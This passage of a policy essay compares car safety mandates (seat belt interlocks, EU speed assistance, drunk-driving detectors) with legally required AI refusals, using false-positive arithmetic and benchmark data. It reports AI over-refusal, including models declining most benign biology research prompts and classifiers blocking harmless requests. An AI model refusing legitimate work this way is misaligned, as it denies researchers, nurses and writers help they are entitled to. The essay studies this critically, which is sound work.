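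A narrow AI mandate would disrupt far fewer people's habits than the interlock did, because most drivers in the early 1970s drove without a seat belt several times a day. Very few people ever ask for help making a nerve agent, so requiring models to refuse such requests would affect almost nobody. A law against models discussing drug doses, giving medical advice or role-playing a romance with adults would be much more like the interlock, because it would interrupt things that many people already do and see nothing wrong with.

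The distinction between protecting users and protecting others also favors narrow mandates. If a law made models refuse to advise adults on week-long fasts, people would naturally complain of "unacceptable governmental intrusion." Current state laws mostly avoid this problem because their strictest rules apply to children. New York's 2025 law covers adults, but it requires a crisis referral rather than a refusal, so it is closer to a seat belt reminder than to an interlock.

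Industry opposition would depend on what the law required. Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA later avoided conflict by mostly requiring technologies that carmakers were already installing. Legislators could do the same by requiring refusals that the large AI developers have already adopted. Few users would notice, and those developers would have little reason to object. But Mashaw and Harfst also point out that the technologies might have spread almost as widely without the rules. A similar AI law would mainly affect developers whose models refuse less than the rest, and any who later wanted to weaken their safeguards.

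Haste is the easiest of these mistakes to avoid. A trial of a required refusal should last several months and include ordinary people using the model for their own purposes, since annoyance and circumvention both grew with time in 1974. Its results should include conversations in which the safeguard malfunctions. A developer could run this trial with a small share of its users before the law applied to everyone.

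A failed mandate could also do lasting damage. In 1974, Congress went further than fixing the interlock or letting drivers switch it off. It restricted reminders that had annoyed people much less, gave itself a veto over air bags, and took away the grants for state belt laws. If a broad refusal law made chatbots noticeably worse for millions of adults, legislators might forbid regulators to require any refusals, including the few that protect other people from mass killing. Anyone who cares most about those few refusals has a reason to keep them out of a law that also covers lesser harms.

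## Is a restriction that the driver can override enough? Speed assistance

Drivers had no permitted way to override the seat belt interlock, and about a third of them ended up driving cars in which someone had disabled it. The European Union has required speed assistance in every new car sold since July 2024, but drivers can override it at any moment. If that slows people down enough, lawmakers could apply a restriction to everyone without provoking the anger that the interlock caused in 1974. The trials suggest that an overridable limit reduces speeding, but that the people who speed most also override it most. The EU also lets manufacturers install a simple warning instead, which probably reduces speeding much less.

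### What the law requires and what drivers can turn off

The European Commission's regulation requires every car to show the driver the speed limit. It also permits four responses to speeding, and a manufacturer can choose one as mild as a light and a beep. When the rules came out, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, urged manufacturers to go beyond this minimum (*Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, 2021).

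Drivers can switch off the whole system or only its warning or control part. Manufacturers may also let drivers silence the sound while keeping a visual warning, or mute a single alert. A light must stay on while the whole system is off, and turning the system back on can't take more steps than turning it off. Manufacturers can have the system turn back on at the next start only if the driver's door has been opened, presumably so that restarting a stalled engine doesn't turn it back on.

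The regulation also requires manufacturers to report the share of driving done with the system on and off, how often drivers kept to the limit or overrode it, and how long they left the system on. National authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years, starting in July 2024. These figures would be much better evidence than the surveys and small tests that most of the public debate relies on.

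### What the trials measured

*The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Carsten, 2016) lists trials of speed assistance in eight European countries. The earliest began in real traffic in Sweden in 1999. The British trials, which Oliver Carsten helped lead, are especially useful here because the cars recorded every override. The researchers fitted 20 Skodas with a system that ignored the accelerator once the car reached the speed limit and braked gently if it still went too fast. Drivers could override the system by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the pedal, and it enforced the limit again once their speed fell below it.

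Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analyzed data from 79 drivers who each used one of these cars for six months. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four, and off for the last. With it on, people drove a significantly smaller share of their distance above the limit on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. On 60 mph roads, which were mostly rural, they had seldom exceeded the limit even without it. The system reduced very high speeds much more than average speeds. Once it was off again, speeding returned to about its earlier level, much as drunk driving returned after alcohol interlocks were removed.

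Drivers overrode the system for 16.3 percent of the distance they drove on 70 mph roads and 8.1 percent on 30 mph roads. On 20 mph roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are most exposed, they overrode it for 13.3 percent, though the cars covered only 1,635 kilometers there. Lai and colleagues saw "a general tendency for those who need it most to use it least." Men overrode it more than women, younger drivers did so more than older ones, and drivers who had said they intended to speed overrode it more than those who hadn't.

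People who intended to speed overrode the system more often than everyone else only on 70 mph roads; on 30 mph roads, they overrode it about as often. Speeding also fell in every group, so even the reluctant drivers slowed down some of the time. But the trials may well understate the problem, because all the participants were volunteers and the researchers had turned away people with drunk-driving convictions or more than two accidents in three years.

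The same project compared the overridable and compulsory forms directly, but only in a driving simulator. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) reports that 26 people followed slow cars along a country road, with an override on one visit and without it on another. When they had the override, they overtook as often as with no speed assistance, because they overrode the limit to pass. When they could not override the limit, they attempted about half as many overtakes and completed 59 percent fewer.

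Less overtaking should mean fewer crashes, but the overtakes that people still attempted were riskier under the compulsory limit. Drivers tended to cut in more sharply, and where the passing lane ended, they spent about a second longer in the hatched area that cars are supposed to keep out of. A hard limit can therefore create some danger by stopping people from finishing something they have already started.

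New York City tried something close to a hard limit on its own vehicles, a device that keeps them from accelerating once they are going 11 mph over the speed limit. Drivers can't turn it off, but a dashboard button suspends it for 15 seconds so they can deal with an emergency or merge onto a highway. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles that had the device with 270 similar ones that didn't, for 60 days before and after activation.

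They counted only the time when a driver could plausibly have been speeding, which excluded traffic jams and red lights. The share of this time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17 to 1.14 percent, a drop of 64 percent. In the comparison vehicles it rose slightly, from 3.13 to 3.43 percent. Speeding by up to 11 mph did not change, which is good evidence that the device caused the drop, since it acts only when a driver is more than 11 mph over the limit.

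The city has also reported that vehicles with the device stayed within its settings about 99 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the device made a difference, because a rough calculation from the evaluation's figures suggests that vehicles were within those settings for about 99.3 percent of driving time before it was turned on.

Drivers of the first 50 cars used the override hundreds of times in four months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). That is at most about five times per car per month. But city employees have good reason to be careful, because their employer tracks its vehicles in real time. Private motorists would probably use the override more often.

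The city also fitted the device to vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. In 130 of these, the time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49 percent in the month after installation. There was no comparison group, and vehicles chosen for an unusually bad record often improve anyway, so the device may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the result is encouraging. It doesn't contradict the British one, because the worst drivers in the British trials could ignore the limit for as long as they liked, while those in New York had to keep pressing a button.

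### Forecasts of lives saved

None of these trials was large enough to show an effect on deaths. Researchers instead forecast the lives saved by putting the change in speed into a formula that relates speed to crashes. In one well-known formula, injury crashes rise with the square of the average speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power. If the average speed falls by 5 percent, this formula predicts about 10 percent fewer injury crashes (1 − 0.95²) and about 19 percent fewer fatal ones (1 − 0.95⁴). Small changes in speed can therefore produce large predicted savings in lives, and a mistake in the formula would distort the forecast.

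Carsten used other formulas of this kind to compare the three forms of speed assistance. *Intelligent speed adaptation* (Carsten and Tate, 2005) had earlier given a forecast for a compulsory system on every vehicle. The 2008 project summary included a forecast for Britain in 2045, assuming that the government would by then have required speed assistance in all vehicles and abolished the override.

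| Forecast | Form of speed assistance | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carsten | Warning | 2.7% | – |
| Carsten | Overridable limit | 12.0% | – |
| Carsten | Compulsory limit | 28.9% | 50% |
| Carsten and Tate | Compulsory limit | 20% | 37% |
| Carsten and colleagues | Compulsory limit, from 2045 | 38% of serious, 23% of slight | 42% |

Carsten estimates that allowing an override loses more than half the benefit of a compulsory limit. Drivers in the British trials used the override for only about a twelfth of their distance on 30 mph roads, but they probably used it when they most wanted to go fast, so the miles they exempted were among the most dangerous. Judging a restriction by the share of driving it covers can therefore understate how much benefit an override removes.

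The largest forecasts are also for a system that EU law prohibits, because drivers must be able to exceed the limit. A warning, the cheapest option the law allows, has a predicted benefit less than a quarter that of an overridable limit. Carsten wanted the EU to require the overridable limit. The forecasts of 37 and 50 percent fewer deaths do not apply to the current mandate.

### What drivers have done since the mandate

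Surveys suggest that many people turn speed assistance off. *Is technology ruining new cars* (Which?) reports that 46 percent of British drivers surveyed turned it off at least some of the time, more than for any other safety feature. IAM RoadSmart (2025), a road safety charity, gives the same percentage for drivers who "regularly" turn it off. Both figures probably come from the same survey, in which case the charity has overstated the result. Britain doesn't require speed assistance, although most new cars sold there have it.

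German truck drivers seem more tolerant of speed assistance. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 of them, in which 59 percent did not always use their assistance systems. Lane keeping was switched off most often, at 56 percent, while trans.info puts the figure for speed assistance at only 16 percent.

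These surveys don't show how much driving people do with the system off. Someone who turned it off once, on a road where it had the wrong speed limit, counts the same as someone who turns it off every morning. People may also support a rule but exempt themselves from it. In research by the British charity Brake, two thirds of drivers wanted speed assistance and similar systems to be mandatory, but 35 percent had switched off at least one safety feature.

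### When the car has the wrong speed limit

In June 2026, the British testing organization Thatcham Research published results from three cars that its staff had driven for about 4,500 miles. The EU's approval test measures the share of the distance for which a car shows the right limit. Thatcham also checked whether the car was right each time the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives both results:

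| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, at changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG therefore showed the wrong limit after about a quarter of the changes but still scored above the EU's 90 percent threshold. Suppose a 100-mile drive has 40 changes of limit. If the car gets ten of them wrong but corrects itself within a mile each time, it is wrong for at most ten miles and scores at least 90 percent. Long stretches of highway where the limit stays the same raise the score further, although they hardly test the system.

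All three cars at times displayed speed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. Awan (2026) notes in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that a car can brake or accelerate sharply as a result if its cruise control follows the displayed limit. Three cars are a small sample, though, and according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham itself says that their systems represent only about 10 percent of those in new cars.

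Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani said that such errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off." That is plausible, but Thatcham tested cars and didn't study why drivers turn the system off. Which? found that most people who had turned it off felt they didn't need it. Better cameras and maps would help drivers who want to obey the limit and get annoyed by false alarms, but not drivers who break it on purpose.

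Euro NCAP, the independent body that gives new cars their safety stars, had already started to change its tests. It used to check speed assistance on a 100-kilometer route, and it had rated the systems in both the MG and BMW's 5 Series "adequate." According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, from 2026 it drives each model for more than 2,000 kilometers in at least three countries, with extra sensors to establish the true speed limit. This produces thousands of test points, and Euro NCAP says the new tests focus on reliability and on whether drivers accept the systems. It also now gives credit for physical buttons. McNamara (2026) reports in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* that Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery has also promised to improve driver assistance.

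A poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market, so Thatcham wants the law to change too. Al-Ani suggested requiring cars to identify the new speed limit correctly at 90 percent of changes, which only the BMW would have done.

The EU may instead make the restriction stronger. Petrík (2026) reports in *Pípanie bola len predohra* that the Commission is considering a new generation of speed assistance that could cut engine power, and Pravda's *Pribudne v aute ďalší „policajt“?* suggests that it could arrive from 2030. Accuracy would then matter much more, because a false limit could hold a car at 30 mph on a road where everyone else is doing 60, while a false warning is only a nuisance. New York had this problem where highways run above or beside ordinary streets, and staff had to correct the map by hand so that drivers wouldn't need the override.

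### What drivers say they would accept

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked 1,802 US drivers about hypothetical speed assistance systems. According to Yahoodik and colleagues, 63.8 percent would accept a warning, 50 percent a pedal that pushes back, and 51.5 percent a system that prevents the car from accelerating past the speed limit. People who often speed were less willing to accept any of them.

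Drivers might like speed assistance less if a law required it. Most people in NHTSA's 1971 trial said they would accept the seat belt interlock, but Congress banned the requirement three years later. The British drivers at least gave their opinions after months of using speed assistance. Their satisfaction fell at first and then rose, while annoyance with the seat belt interlock seemed to grow. The override may partly explain the difference, though the British drivers were also volunteers.

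Of these drivers, 54 percent would have the system in their own car if using it were voluntary, but 62 percent approved of requiring it in all new cars and 56 percent approved of making everyone use it. It can be reasonable to want a rule for everyone more than a device for oneself. The drivers felt less safe with the system in fast-moving traffic, which would be less of a problem if other cars had to keep to the limit too.

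### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

Some US lawmakers would rather restrict drivers who have already been caught. In February 2024, the District of Columbia passed the country's first law requiring people convicted of speeding or reckless driving to have a limiter in their car. Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025. Yahoodik and colleagues also describe a New York bill for drivers who get at least six speeding tickets in a year or 11 license points in 18 months. Jervis (2026) reports in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* that British campaigners want something similar.

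In 2024, California's legislature instead passed a bill requiring speed warnings in all new cars from 2030, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He argued that vehicle safety standards are a federal responsibility, that a separate California rule would create a patchwork of rules, and that NHTSA was already studying the technology, none of which was an objection to speed warnings themselves.

A crash that killed nine people shows why a limiter for known offenders is appealing. The driver had a history of speeding and ran a red light at 103 mph on local streets. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, responded by recommending speed assistance in all new vehicles, but it would accept a system that only warns the driver. A warning seems very unlikely to have stopped someone driving at 103 mph, though a limiter might have.

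Targeting offenders also makes a strict limit easier to defend, because a court or agency has evidence against each person. Even people who dislike speed assistance tend to accept it for offenders. One British truck driver who tested it for six weeks trusted it less over time, but still thought it was justified for novices, speeding offenders and people who had just got their licenses back. Motorcyclists in a separate test also thought it was most justified for young or novice riders and offenders.

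However, such laws reach few of the people who speed. About half of US drivers admit to driving at least 15 mph over the limit in the past month, according to Claims Journal (2024), and most of them will never meet New York's proposed threshold. Offenders can also borrow another car or ignore the order, as many people do with alcohol interlocks. A mild restriction on all drivers and a strict one on known offenders therefore serve different purposes, and a government could reasonably adopt both.

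New York's fleet managers can also change a vehicle's settings remotely, so they could reduce override access for a driver who keeps misusing it without reducing it for everyone else.

### When an AI refusal should have an override

AI models can also restrict users to different degrees. A model can answer a question and add a warning. It can ask the user to confirm a risky step or explain what they need, which is a little like an accelerator pedal that pushes back. It can follow a default that the user may change, or it can refuse. The evidence from cars suggests that the choice of restriction should depend on why someone might do harm.

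Warnings and confirmations should work best against carelessness. If an AI agent is about to delete a folder or email 10,000 customers, asking for confirmation lets the user catch a mistake they would usually want to catch. Someone asking about combining two medicines will probably also welcome a warning. But a person who plans to poison someone will click "confirm," just as the drivers who most wanted to speed pressed the override. A law that required only a confirmation step for dangerous requests would mostly slow down people who meant no harm.

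A chatbot's defaults could reset after each conversation, as speed assistance does at each start. An adult who wants the chatbot to write graphic violence for a horror story could turn that on for one conversation, and the ordinary setting would return for whoever uses the account next. A novelist who does this every day would find it tiresome, so the setting should last longer for people who regularly need it. If developers make every override a chore, users will look for a way to turn off the whole system or choose a different model.

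Developers and regulators could also learn from overrides where a restriction is wrong. The law could require developers to report how often users override each default, as totals that don't reveal anyone's conversations, much as the EU requires of carmakers. If users constantly override a warning about medicine doses, the warning may be too broad, or users may be ignoring good advice. Someone would need to check a sample of cases before relaxing the warning.

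Tests of refusals should concentrate on difficult requests, for the same reason that Thatcham checked changes in the speed limit. Most conversations with a chatbot raise no safety question. A developer could truthfully report that its model made the right decision in 99 percent of conversations, even if the model was wrong in a quarter of those where refusing was a serious possibility.

Where a flat refusal is necessary, it should come early. Drivers in the simulator got into trouble when the limit stopped them halfway through overtaking, and an AI agent that refuses halfway through moving a hospital's records could do more damage than one that declined the job at the start or finished it. Developers should make models check for forbidden steps before starting, and stop in a safe state if they find one later.

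For some harms, any override is too dangerous. A New York driver who presses the button gets 15 seconds of extra speed, and nearly always nothing bad happens, whereas a user who gets working instructions for a nerve agent can keep them forever and share them. Losing half the benefit of a restriction may be justified to gain public acceptance when the harm is speeding, but not when a single failure could kill thousands of people. Models should refuse requests for help with weapons like these, whatever the user confirms or promises. The same applies to sexual images of children, for which there is no legitimate demand. The few researchers who need dangerous technical information for their work should get it through separate access that someone else approves in advance.

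## How accurate must a block be? Impairment detection and mistaken refusals

When speed assistance misreads a sign, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. If an impairment detector wrongly flags a driver as drunk, the driver might not be able to drive at all. In 2021 Congress ordered these detectors for all new cars. Five years later NHTSA still hasn't written the standard, largely because every detector makes too many mistakes. AI refusals have the same problem, but it is more severe because dangerous requests are probably rarer than drunk drivers and harder to recognize.

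### What Congress ordered

The order is in Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, a section supporters call the HALT Act after an earlier bill. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) describes two ways carmakers could comply, separately or in combination. The car could passively monitor how someone drives and "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired," or it could passively detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit of 0.08. In both cases the car must then "prevent or limit" its own operation. Section 24220 doesn't specify how accurate the detection has to be.

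NHTSA's final rule was due in November 2024. The law allows up to three more years if a standard can't yet meet the general legal requirements for vehicle standards, as long as the agency explains the delay to Congress every year. Carmakers would have two to three years to comply after the rule is issued. The latest report to Congress, from February 2026, has a section for the anticipated timeline that Congress had asked for, but the section contains no date.

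### Why there is still no standard

NHTSA has worked with carmakers since 2008 on sensors that measure alcohol in the breath or through the skin. Some states are testing the breath sensor in government vehicles, but the driver has to blow toward that version, so it isn't passive. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over 0.08. Many new cars have a camera pointed at the driver, but most of these systems are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA knew of one company that had announced a camera system for detecting alcohol impairment in production cars.

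Detecting alcohol is easier for an interlock than for a passive sensor, because the driver blows straight into the interlock and NHTSA tests it with samples well below and well above its set point. A passive sensor measures breath that has mixed with the air in the car, and it must distinguish a driver at 0.07, who is legal in most states, from one at 0.08. NHTSA says the error rate near the limit is still unacceptably high. A designated driver taking three drunk friends home is also a hard case for any sensor that samples the air.

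Cameras have a different weakness because tired people and drunk people can look alike. In its January 2024 request for comments, NHTSA listed distinguishing between kinds of impairment as an unsolved problem, along with false positives, where a detector blocks someone who was doing nothing wrong. At that point it was considering alcohol, drowsiness and distraction, but not other drugs. The agency received more than 3,000 comments and was still analyzing them two years later.

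Even a perfect detector would leave open what the car should do after detecting alcohol. If the car hasn't moved yet, the system can keep it parked, but if it's already on a highway, stopping in the lane could cause the crash that the system is supposed to prevent. NHTSA is still studying the alternatives.

The agency still expects mature technology to have a "dramatic impact" on road safety. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths.

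### The "kill switch" fight

*Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) explains that the law doesn't provide for the government to turn off people's cars, although opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and some describe it that way. The car would make the decision on its own. That should reassure people who fear remote control, but a driver whose car wrongly decides they are drunk is still stranded.

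Privacy is a better objection. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the main group behind the law, replies in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the law doesn't authorize anyone to collect, store or sell driver data, and that MADD rejects any technology that gives the police or the government access. But a law can fail to authorize collection without forbidding it. The EU's rules for speed assistance limit what the system may record. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must settle before it can propose a rule.

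Opponents in Congress have mostly tried to cut off the money for writing the rule. In November 2023 the House rejected such an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, 229 to 201. Massie tried again in January 2026 and lost by more, 268 to 164, according to *Killswitch Engage* (Molina, 2026). One supporter of the amendment said on the floor that Congress shouldn't "punish everybody in the country" for what some people do. Representative James Clyburn called it "inappropriate and reckless" to use a spending bill to impede the technology. Democrats also warned that the amendment could keep the compromise spending package it was attached to from passing, ArcaMax reported. Some of the 268 may therefore have voted no to protect the package.

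Opponents won a vote in June 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee adopted a similar amendment by 33 to 26, according to *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Moran, 2026) in the conservative outlet Breitbart. Two Republicans, Michael Cloud and Celeste Maloy, and a Democrat, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, sponsored the amendment. Cloud objected to a system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect." Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported that the committee approved the whole transportation and housing bill hours later, by 34 to 27.

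The amendment would bar NHTSA from spending the bill's money on Section 24220 but would let the transportation secretary study ways to prevent drunk driving deaths. MADD (2026) complained that this replaces a required rule with a study that the secretary "may" carry out. In the text that the U.S. Congress printed on June 5, the study can't include remote "kill switch" technology, which no one had required. It also can't include in-vehicle technology that monitors "biometric, or behavioral data," or anything else "invasive or coercive." Read strictly, these limits exclude most of what Section 24220 requires, because a camera that watches the driver's eyes monitors behavior and any device that keeps a car parked is coercive in some sense.

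The block on funds has not become law. The bill, H.R. 9170, was on the House calendar in July with no floor vote, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9170 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted its own version in November, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text. The government is running on a temporary measure at 2026 spending levels, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). That measure expires on December 11. Congress will most likely extend it into February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). If so, H.R. 9170 will lapse with the current Congress in early January, and opponents will have to start again in the next one.

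Even if the funding block passed, it would cover only money from that bill, and Section 24220 would remain law. Representative Chip Roy of Texas proposed repealing the section outright in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026), but it was still law when the committee voted to defund it. Congress banned the seat belt interlock in the 1970s after a year of complaints from drivers, whereas the backlash against this device has come before anyone has driven a car with it.

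### How many blocks would be correct

Accuracy is such a problem because so few trips involve an impaired driver. According to NHTSA's figures, Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and about 127 million of these, or fewer than one in 1,700, involve an alcohol-impaired driver.

Suppose every car had a detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time, for sober and impaired drivers alike.

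- Of the 127 million impaired trips, it would block about 126.9 million and miss 127,000.
- Of the nearly 226.9 billion sober trips, it would wrongly block one in 1,000, or about 227 million.

The total is about 354 million blocks, of which only 36 percent are correct. The rest would stop sober drivers. The US has somewhat over 230 million licensed drivers, so that is about one mistaken block per driver per year.

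The number of trips comes from a 2022 survey, but the number of impaired trips is for 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. The count of impaired trips also depends on people admitting to drunk driving. If the true number of impaired trips were twice as high, about 53 percent of blocks would be correct.

The result depends mostly on how the detector treats sober drivers. If it caught only 90 percent of impaired trips, the share of correct blocks would barely change, from 36 to 34 percent. Changing the error rate for sober drivers makes far more difference:

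| Sober trips wrongly blocked | Mistaken blocks per year | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 98% |

NHTSA says that 99.9 percent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both impaired drivers whom the system misses and sober ones whom it blocks. That is much lower than 227 million, and the agency doesn't explain how it got its estimate. The estimate may be lower because only new cars would have the detector. They are roughly a twentieth of the cars on US roads in any year, so the first year of a mandate would produce about 11 million mistaken blocks. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) uses the agency's warning to argue that the technology could strand sober drivers. On these figures, the warning may understate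 the problem once most cars have the device.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which drivers are wrongly blocked. If a detector makes nearly all its mistakes on people with a blood alcohol level of 0.07, it will wrongly block far fewer than one sober trip in 1,000, because most drivers have drunk nothing. Those mistakes would also be easier to defend. A rule should therefore specify how often a car may block someone with no alcohol in their blood, separately from how it treats people near the limit.

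### Whether 36 percent is good enough

A system can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistaken, as long as a mistaken block costs little and a correct one sometimes saves a life. NHTSA estimates that deaths in crashes caused by alcohol cost society about $165 billion in 2023. Dividing this by 227 million mistaken blocks gives about $730 per block. If detectors prevented all of those deaths, the mistakes would outweigh the lives saved only if each one cost the driver more than $730 on average. If detectors prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be $73.

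That is more favorable than "64 percent of blocks are wrong" suggests. Most people would much rather wait ten minutes than pay $73. But the calculation leaves out the price of the devices, and an average gives little information about the worst cases, such as a parent driving a child to the hospital or someone fleeing a violent partner. Drivers may not judge the system this way either. Stories of stranded motorists probably helped end the seat belt interlock, although most drivers never had a malfunction.

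A second test could prevent most of the mistaken blocks. When the passive detector flags a driver, the car could require a breath test instead of blocking the driver at once. If the breath tester wrongly failed one sober driver in 1,000, and its errors were independent of the detector's, the 227 million mistaken blocks would fall to about 227,000. The other sober drivers would lose only the time the test takes. A drunk driver could ask a sober friend to take the test, and NHTSA would have to decide whether the law's word "passively" allows a breath test. But adding one would make a detector with 99.9 percent accuracy far more usable than the simple calculation implies.

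### The same sum for an AI service

Nobody has published figures like NHTSA's for AI, so these numbers are invented. Suppose an AI service gets a billion requests, and one in 100,000 is from someone who would use the answer to cause serious harm. The service refuses 95 percent of those harmful requests and 0.1 percent of the others.

Suppose an AI service receives about a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. It refuses 9,500 of the harmful requests and answers 99.9 percent of the harmless ones. It still refuses about a million harmless requests, so less than 1 percent of its refusals are correct. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could refuse only about one harmless request in 105,000.

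As with cars, this doesn't show that the refusals are a mistake. Annoying a million users would be justified if the 9,500 requests were for help making a nerve agent, but absurd if they were for help cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning when they contrast phishing emails with nude images.

The million mistaken refusals wouldn't be spread evenly over users either. Nurses, toxicologists, crime novelists and security engineers would get most of them, because their ordinary work involves requests that sound dangerous. Someone who is refused every day will notice it much more than a driver whose car fails to start once a year, and is more likely to look for another AI model.

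### Measured rates of mistaken refusal

Researchers have tested over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, since at least 2023. An early benchmark, XSTest, had 250 safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. Current models rarely refuse such questions, so researchers now use harder ones.

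OR-Bench-Hard, one of the harder sets, collects harmless prompts that earlier models tended to refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6 percent of them. A separate classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. Nearly three quarters of the mistaken refusals therefore came from the classifier. A developer could fix many of them by adjusting the classifier's threshold, but this would also let more dangerous requests through.

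Mistaken refusals seem to have been a much worse problem for biologists. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology research prompts, including 12 benign ones that each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of those 60 attempts, or 92 percent. It also refused every borderline prompt, so it hardly distinguished borderline prompts from benign ones. By contrast, across all the prompts, benign or not, DeepSeek R1 refused none of 180 attempts, and Mistral Large 3 refused one.

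Twelve prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic has since released newer models. But the contrast shows that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Opus 4.7 would come first in a test that rewarded refusals, and DeepSeek R1 in one that penalized mistaken refusals. Neither result would show that the model could distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. The rates also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent of attempts with the original framing and 87 percent with another.

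Rates in everyday use are far lower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that a classifier aimed at weapons-related requests raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that refuses about 0.05 percent of traffic. It works in two stages, like the passive detector backed by a breath tester. A classifier that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier.

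Even 0.05 percent is 500,000 refusals per billion requests. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, at most one in 50 of those refusals could be correct. The low average is compatible with the 92 percent for biology prompts because very few people ask a chatbot about biological research. A developer that reports only the average may not notice that its model is nearly useless to biology researchers.

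Over-refusal doesn't reliably decline with each release. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked older open-weight models to do simple tasks while playing a person from a particular social group. Newer Llama and Qwen models wrongly refused less often than their predecessors, but Google's Gemma 2 models did so more often. Refusal rates also varied by task, with one Qwen model refusing 17 percent of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive but only 0.15 percent when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

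Researchers don't agree on how to count refusals. A common shortcut is to search the start of each response for phrases such as "I can't help with that." *Door-in-the-Face Requests* compared this with judging what each response did, on a large set of prompts that included some harmful ones. The phrase search overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 32.8 percent instead of 20.9, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. It understated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0 percent instead of 11.5, because that model refuses in a more conversational style. GPT-5 mini seems to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5 by the first method and less than twice as often by the second. Any law that set a maximum refusal rate would have to specify how to count refusals.

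### Can a rule state the required accuracy?

US law makes this difficult for cars. A federal vehicle standard must be practicable and use objective terms. NHTSA takes this to mean that a carmaker must be able to know "with certainty" before selling a car whether it will pass the agency's test. A requirement that detectors be right on 99.9 percent of all trips in America would fail this condition, because nobody could check it in advance.

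NHTSA's solution is to test with artificial drivers. It has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, so that every car is tested with exactly the same sample, and it is considering an equivalent for touch sensors. The agency can't finish the test procedures yet, partly because no production car has a sensor to try them on. Cameras would need different tools, since nobody has an artificial driver that realistically imitates a drunk person's eye movements.

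Human volunteers are more realistic, but testers would need a great many of them. Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, compared a driver-monitoring camera with police officers, using 36 adults who drove a simulator sober and at four alcohol levels. A study of that size can show whether a camera is promising, but it can't confirm an error rate of one in 1,000. Even if a detector cleared all 36 sober drivers, it might still wrongly flag up to 8 percent of sober drivers in general. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 sober drives without a mistake.

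The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* argues against the mandate mainly on the grounds that passive sensors are inaccurate. This is a strong argument against requiring these devices now, but it doesn't establish how accurate a future device would have to be. NHTSA says it hasn't decided that either.

A developer can run 300,000 harmless prompts through an AI model overnight, although people would still have to check that the prompts were harmless and the answers adequate. Choosing prompts that resemble what people really ask is harder. China already has a standard with numerical requirements, which gives some idea of how such a rule works.

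### China's refusal rates

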